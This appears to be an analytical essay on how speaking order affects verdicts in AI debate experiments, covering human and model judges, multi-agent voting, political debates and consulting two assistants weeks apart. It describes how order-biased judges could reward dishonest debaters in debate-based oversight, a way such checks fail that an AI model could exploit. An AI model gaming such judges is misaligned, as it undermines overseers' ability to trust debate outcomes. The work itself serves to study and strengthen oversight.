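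Liu and colleagues write in their appendix that they balanced the speaking order so that position effects could be estimated without confounding. The true side did speak first in half of the stories, which separates position from truth overall, but not from differences between the stories. Their analysis of correct verdicts has speaking position as its only predictor and does not correct for the story. It gives a p-value below 0.001 because it treats the 369 participants as independent evidence, although they judged only four stories. A simple t-test on the four percentages in the table gives a p-value of about 0.13.

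A little evidence suggests that the first two stories were not easier for every reader. Before recruiting participants, the researchers had six language models judge the same debates. On the four unmanipulated debates, the models were right in 5 of 12 verdicts when the true side spoke first and in 8 of 12 when it spoke second. The models chose the first speaker's side in 9 of 24 verdicts, while people chose it in 51 of 72. But a story that is easy for a person may be hard for a model, and 24 verdicts on four texts is a small sample.

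The format does offer a reason to expect primacy. The first speaker introduced the case to readers who knew nothing about it, and chose which facts to start with. If jurors fit evidence into a story, as Pennington and Hastie proposed, readers may have built theirs around the first account. The second speaker had the last rebuttal but could not introduce new evidence. In the manipulated debates, the researchers rewrote one side's speeches and left the other side's unchanged, so when they rewrote the first speaker's argument, the second speaker's replies addressed a version that readers never saw.

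To find out whether order mattered, the researchers would need to generate each debate again with the other side opening. That would increase the number of unmanipulated debate texts from four to eight.

### The same arguments in both orders

In their 2026 experiments, Carro and colleagues tested order without this problem. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated 100 pairs of statements about science and technology. One pair was about whether the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s or only funded research into them and then lost interest. Each debater had three turns of at most 100 words. Both wrote simultaneously, so the researchers could swap the two arguments within each round without disturbing the replies. They made two versions of each debate from the same arguments, one with the true side first in every round and one with it second.

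The judges included three small open models, Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-3-4B. In some conditions, the researchers wrote a belief about the general topic into a judge's standing instructions. For example, the instructions could include the correct belief that supersonic aircraft exist or the false belief that nobody has managed to build a reliable one. The judge then chose between the two more specific statements, once before reading the debate and once after.

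Gemma judges with the correct belief were right 77.0 per cent of the time before the debate. Afterwards they were right 94.8 per cent of the time if the true side came first and 29.3 per cent if it came second. The table compares them with the other judges that had the correct belief.

| Judge | Correct before the debate | Correct after, true side first | Correct after, true side second | Net recency score |
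|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 81.5% | 89.6% | 58.6% | −31.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 81.0% | 86.5% | 53.5% | −33.0 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 77.0% | 94.8% | 29.3% | −65.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 91.4% | 90.9% | 96.0% | +5.1 |

Swapping the order of the arguments changed Gemma's verdict in at least 65 of every 100 debates. Debate raised its accuracy by 18 percentage points when the honest debater went first and lowered it by 48 when the honest debater went second. Its accuracy after debate, averaged over the two orders, was 62 per cent, which hides this difference. A developer who trained debaters with such a judge and always put the honest one second would reward the dishonest one about 70 per cent of the time.

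The assigned belief did not cause the primacy effect. Without any assigned belief, Llama was right 83.3 per cent of the time when the true side came first and 42.4 per cent when it came second. For Gemma, the figures were 67.7 and 27.3 per cent. The small models with the false belief were also right more often when the true side came first, but still less than half the time (45.8 per cent for Llama, 25.0 for Gemma and 21.9 for Qwen).

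Some of this apparent preference for the first argument may be a preference for the label "1". On the page that human participants saw, Debater 1 defended Statement 1 and came first in each round. If the models' transcripts used the same layout, a judge that tends to answer "1" would seem to favour the first argument. Numbering the statements independently of speaking order would separate the effect of the label from the effect of order.

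Carro and colleagues report no significant order effect when Claude Sonnet 4 judged debates with an assigned belief, whether that belief was correct (p = 0.25) or false (p = 0.75). With the false belief, Claude was right 7.1 per cent of the time when the true side spoke first and 9.1 per cent when it spoke second. But Claude nearly always followed its assigned belief, so there were few close verdicts that order could have changed. A test with no assigned belief would be more informative, since Claude's accuracy after the debate was 79 per cent in that condition.

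For the four other large models, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro, the published figures average the two orders, which hides the direction of any order effect but limits its possible size. If a judge is right 90 per cent of the time overall, the most its accuracy can differ between orders is 100 per cent in one and 80 per cent in the other, so its net recency score is at most 20 points from zero. In general, for an average accuracy of *a* per cent, where *a* is above 50, the limit is 2 × (100 − *a*) points.

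| Judge with no assigned belief | Correct after the debate, both orders | Largest possible order effect |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 96.0% | 8 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.3% | 17 points |
| GPT-5.2 | 90.4% | 19 points |
| GPT-4o | 84.9% | 30 points |

None of these models can therefore have had as large an order effect on these questions as Gemma did. But they did well partly because they already knew most of the answers. Debate is meant for questions where they know less, and on those the order of speakers could have a larger effect.

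The study also had 507 human participants. Carro and colleagues break down their results by type of procedure and by prior belief, but give no separate figures for the two orders. Among the 92 people who read a debate and then answered the same question again on their own, accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent. The final accuracy is compatible with an order effect of up to 85 percentage points, so it rules out very little.

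The raw data could show whether order mattered. Including those who later discussed the question in groups, 324 participants judged a debate on the statement they had just been asked about. If half of them read the true side first, the net recency score would have a standard error of about 5.5 points, so a primacy effect of 22 points, like the one Liu and colleagues report, would be easy to detect. Because the two sides argued simultaneously, any such effect would be due to position alone.

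### When the debaters themselves decide

*When Order Matters* tested models that discuss a question and then vote on it, unlike a judge who only listens. It ran ten combinations of one strong and two weaker models on 798 multiple-choice questions, with four rounds of discussion for each. The strong model spoke either before or after the two weaker ones in every round.

Their measure of influence uses only the questions on which the strong and weak models gave different answers when working alone and the group then adopted one of the two. The strong model's influence is the percentage of these on which the group adopted its answer. It was 79.8 per cent when the strong model spoke first and 58.8 per cent when it spoke last, a net recency score of −21. The groups were right on 68.8 per cent of all questions with the strong model first and 66.4 per cent with it last. The strong model alone was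 right on 62.3 per cent, so discussion helped in both orders.

A strong model that speaks last has to persuade two others or give in, and giving in seems to account for some of its disadvantage. Instructing the strong model to be disagreeable raised its influence from the last position by 9.6 points and the group's accuracy by 1.6. Instructing it to be agreeable lowered its influence by 11.1 points and accuracy by 5.1. A lawyer or an AI system with an assigned side does not give in this way, because it has to defend the same answer to the end. The advantage of speaking first in a group that votes is therefore poor evidence about whether an audience will believe the first or the last advocate.

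The comparison also changes two things at once, because moving the strong model to the end makes it the last speaker and has it face a majority that has already spoken. An experiment by Zhang and colleagues (2026), cited in *When Order Matters*, comes closer to isolating position. They had models form their views independently, then changed only the order of those views in the text the models read before revising their answers. Views placed later had more influence. Speaking first may therefore help a debater by shaping what the others say next, even where later views in a fixed text have more influence.

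Bandaru, Bindley and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing Political Bias in LLMs through Structured Multi-Agent Debate*, tracked how an order effect develops during a discussion. Three copies of a language model played a Republican, a Democrat and an American with no stated politics, and the two partisans tried to win over the neutral one. Each debate had opening statements, ten rounds and closing statements, and the researchers tried all six speaking orders. Another model, Mistral 7B, scored how far each speaker agreed with a proposition on the topic, from 1 to 7.

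Speaking order significantly affected the average scores in debates on abortion, climate change and gun violence. All three speakers took more right-leaning positions in their opening statements and the early rounds when the Republican spoke first, and more left-leaning positions when the Democrat did. By the closing statements, their attitudes tended to be the same regardless of who had opened.

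One possible reason is that a first speaker's head start shrinks as the debate goes on. If every agent speaks once per round, there are 36 speeches, and by the end the opener is only one speech ahead. Another is that the model's own leanings pull the agents towards the same end point, whatever the starting point. In the main experiments, the Republican agents kept moving towards the Democrats' positions, and the neutral agents also ended up nearer to the Democrats. If strong enough, this drift would cancel an order effect that might have lasted among people with firmer opinions.

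For the rest of the study, Bandaru and colleagues used one order, with the neutral agent first, the Republican second and the Democrat third, so the Democrat always spoke last in each round. A recency effect could therefore have helped to move the neutral agent leftwards. The main evidence against this is that closing attitudes tended to be similar across the six orders, but the paper gives no range for any remaining differences.

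### Why the results differ

The experiments on AI debaters differ in who decides, in what the later speaker has read and in how long the debate lasts.

| Experiment | Who decides | What the later speaker has read | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | People | The opponent's speech | First, but mixed up with the story |
| Carro and colleagues, small models | Outside judge | Earlier rounds only | First, strongly |
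| Carro and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4 | Outside judge | Earlier rounds only | No significant effect |
| *When Order Matters* | The debaters, by vote | All earlier speeches | First |
| Bandaru and colleagues | Nobody; a model scores the speakers | All earlier speeches | First at the start, little by the end |

In Carro and colleagues' 2025 debates, by contrast, the judge favoured the second debater, who could reply within the round. They conclude that position bias depends on both the format and the judge. The judge's role is well supported, since the small models and Claude Sonnet 4 read the same debates and only the small models showed a clear bias. The format's role is less certain because, between 2025 and 2026, the researchers changed the judges, the debaters and the subject (from moral dilemmas to questions of fact) along with the format. Having the same judges read both sequential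 and simultaneous debates on the same questions would show how much the format contributes.

A chance to reply doesn't guarantee an advantage. The second speaker in the detective debates had the last rebuttal, yet people chose the first speaker's side more often. This may be a real preference for the first speaker that outweighed any benefit of the rebuttal, or it may come from the choice of stories, in which case the experiment doesn't show how much the rebuttal helped.

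Theories about human audiences do not explain the small models' bias toward the first speaker. People who pay little attention tend to favour the side they heard last, so if small models behaved like inattentive people, they would favour the second speaker. Forgetting doesn't explain the bias either, because a language model has the entire transcript available when it answers. Perhaps a small model accepts the first argument that fits the question and is bad at testing it against the second. Nobody has shown this, and a bias toward the option listed first would produce the same results.

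Debate length alone does not explain the differences in order effects. Liu and colleagues set a minimum viewing time of 61 to 83 seconds for the whole debate, based on a reading speed of 600 words a minute, so their debates were roughly 610 to 830 words long. Carro and colleagues' debates had at most 600 words. Debates of these similar lengths produced a bias towards the first speaker, a much larger bias, or no clear bias, depending on the judge. Length is a better explanation for the political debates, where the order effect shrank within a single discussion, though the model's political drift also grew over the same rounds.

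Readers' freedom to look back may matter more. In the detective debates, people opened the speeches one at a time but could return to those they had read. Engel and colleagues' mock jurors could not go back to earlier evidence, and the Toronto students studied by Mozuraitis and colleagues could not turn back to earlier pages. Both groups showed recency. Qiao and Lagnado found no significant order effect among people who saw each side's evidence together.

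The pattern makes sense if the last speaker's advantage comes partly from the difficulty of remembering what the first speaker said. A reader who can check the first speech has less reason to favour the last speaker. However, these experiments also differ in topic, length and how people gave their judgments, and readers who can look back may not do so. A direct test would prevent a random half of the readers from reopening earlier speeches and record how often the other half reopened them. Listeners cannot look back during a spoken debate, so the results for readers may understate how well the last speaker does there.

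### Asking one system now and its rival weeks later

Few people will judge a formal debate between AI systems, but many will ask two systems the same question at different times. Suppose a woman asks one system whether her town should close its main street to cars, and it argues for closing it. Three weeks later she asks a rival system, which argues against closing it.

One condition in the 2026 experiments by Carro and colleagues resembles the first of her conversations. A single AI system argued for an assigned statement, sometimes true and sometimes false, and the participant could question the system over three rounds. Of the 80 participants, 22.5 per cent switched from the right answer to the wrong one and 20 per cent switched the other way. Their average accuracy hardly changed, but their confidence rose from 57 to 73 on a scale of 100. Among people who read a debate, confidence rose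 by only ten points, and far more switched to the right answer than away from it.

A single persuasive conversation can thus change many people's minds, in either direction, and make them more confident. That confidence might protect the first system's influence when the rival speaks. But the evidence that confident people are harder to persuade is weak. In the same study, people who were less confident before the debate gained about four points more in accuracy than more confident people, though the difference was not statistically significant.

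The participants gave their answers at the end of the session, so these figures measure the first system's immediate effect, not how much of it remains three weeks later. Judges in the detective debates also gave their verdicts straight after reading. For the woman with two assistants, which system has the advantage depends on how much of the first one's effect lasts, and earlier persuasion research suggests that this can vary widely. An article that Pratkanis and colleagues' students had studied carefully lost only a little of its influence after six weeks, whereas most of Chong and Druckman's participants gave more weight to the latest message because the effect of the earlier one had faded.

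The forgetting model shows what different shares would imply. In this invented example, opinion starts at 50 on a scale from 0 to 100, and each system moves it ten points towards its own side. The third column assumes that the woman decides immediately after the second conversation. The fourth assumes that she waits another three weeks, during which both effects shrink by the same proportion as the first did between the conversations.

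| Share of the first system's effect left after three weeks | Opinion of the first system's side after the second conversation | Net recency score, deciding at once | Net recency score, deciding three weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| 75% | 47.5 | +5 | +3.75 |
| 50% | 45 | +10 | +5 |
| 25% | 42.5 | +15 | +3.75 |
| None | 40 | +20 | 0 |

The second system loses its advantage entirely if she waits and the effect of each conversation fades quickly at first, then holds steady. For example, if each conversation loses half its effect in the first three weeks and nothing after that, the two systems have equal influence on her three weeks after the second conversation.

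To estimate the share in practice, researchers would have to contact the same people again after several weeks and compare them with two other groups, one that had no conversation and one that also talked to the rival in between. The second conversation might weaken any remaining effect of the first or remind people of it, and a study of single conversations cannot show which.

Two features of conversations could make their effects last longer than those of a text. The woman writes her own questions and objections, and Greenwald found that people's own reactions predicted their opinions much better than the arguments they remembered did. She may also act on the advice, by signing a petition or telling her neighbours that she supports the closure, and the Yale experiments suggest that such a public stand would make it harder for the rival to persuade her. None of these studies involved an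 AI system, so how much these features add is a guess.

The first system has a further advantage that an experiment with two compulsory speeches leaves out. If its answer satisfies her, she may never ask the rival. Suppose that a share q of users go on to the second system, and a share r of the first system's effect survives until then. With ten-point effects, the net recency score across all users three weeks after the first conversation is

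20 × (q − r)

If everyone consults both systems, q is 1 and the formula gives the third column of the table. If half of the users never consult the rival and half of the first effect survives, the score is zero, because the first system's remaining effect on those who stopped offsets the rival's advantage among those who continued. If only a third continue and half of the first effect still survives, the first system has the advantage. In this simple model, the last system has the overall advantage only when the share of users who consult both systems is larger than the share of the first effect that survives.

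People can also change the format themselves. If the woman saved her first conversation, she can reread it before she decides, so the three weeks matter less. If she pastes it into her conversation with the rival, the rival speaks last and can answer the first system's arguments point by point, while the first system has no chance to respond. If she asked both systems separately on the same day and read the answers only once she had both, she would remove the time gap and the one-sided reply, although one answer would still come first on her screen.
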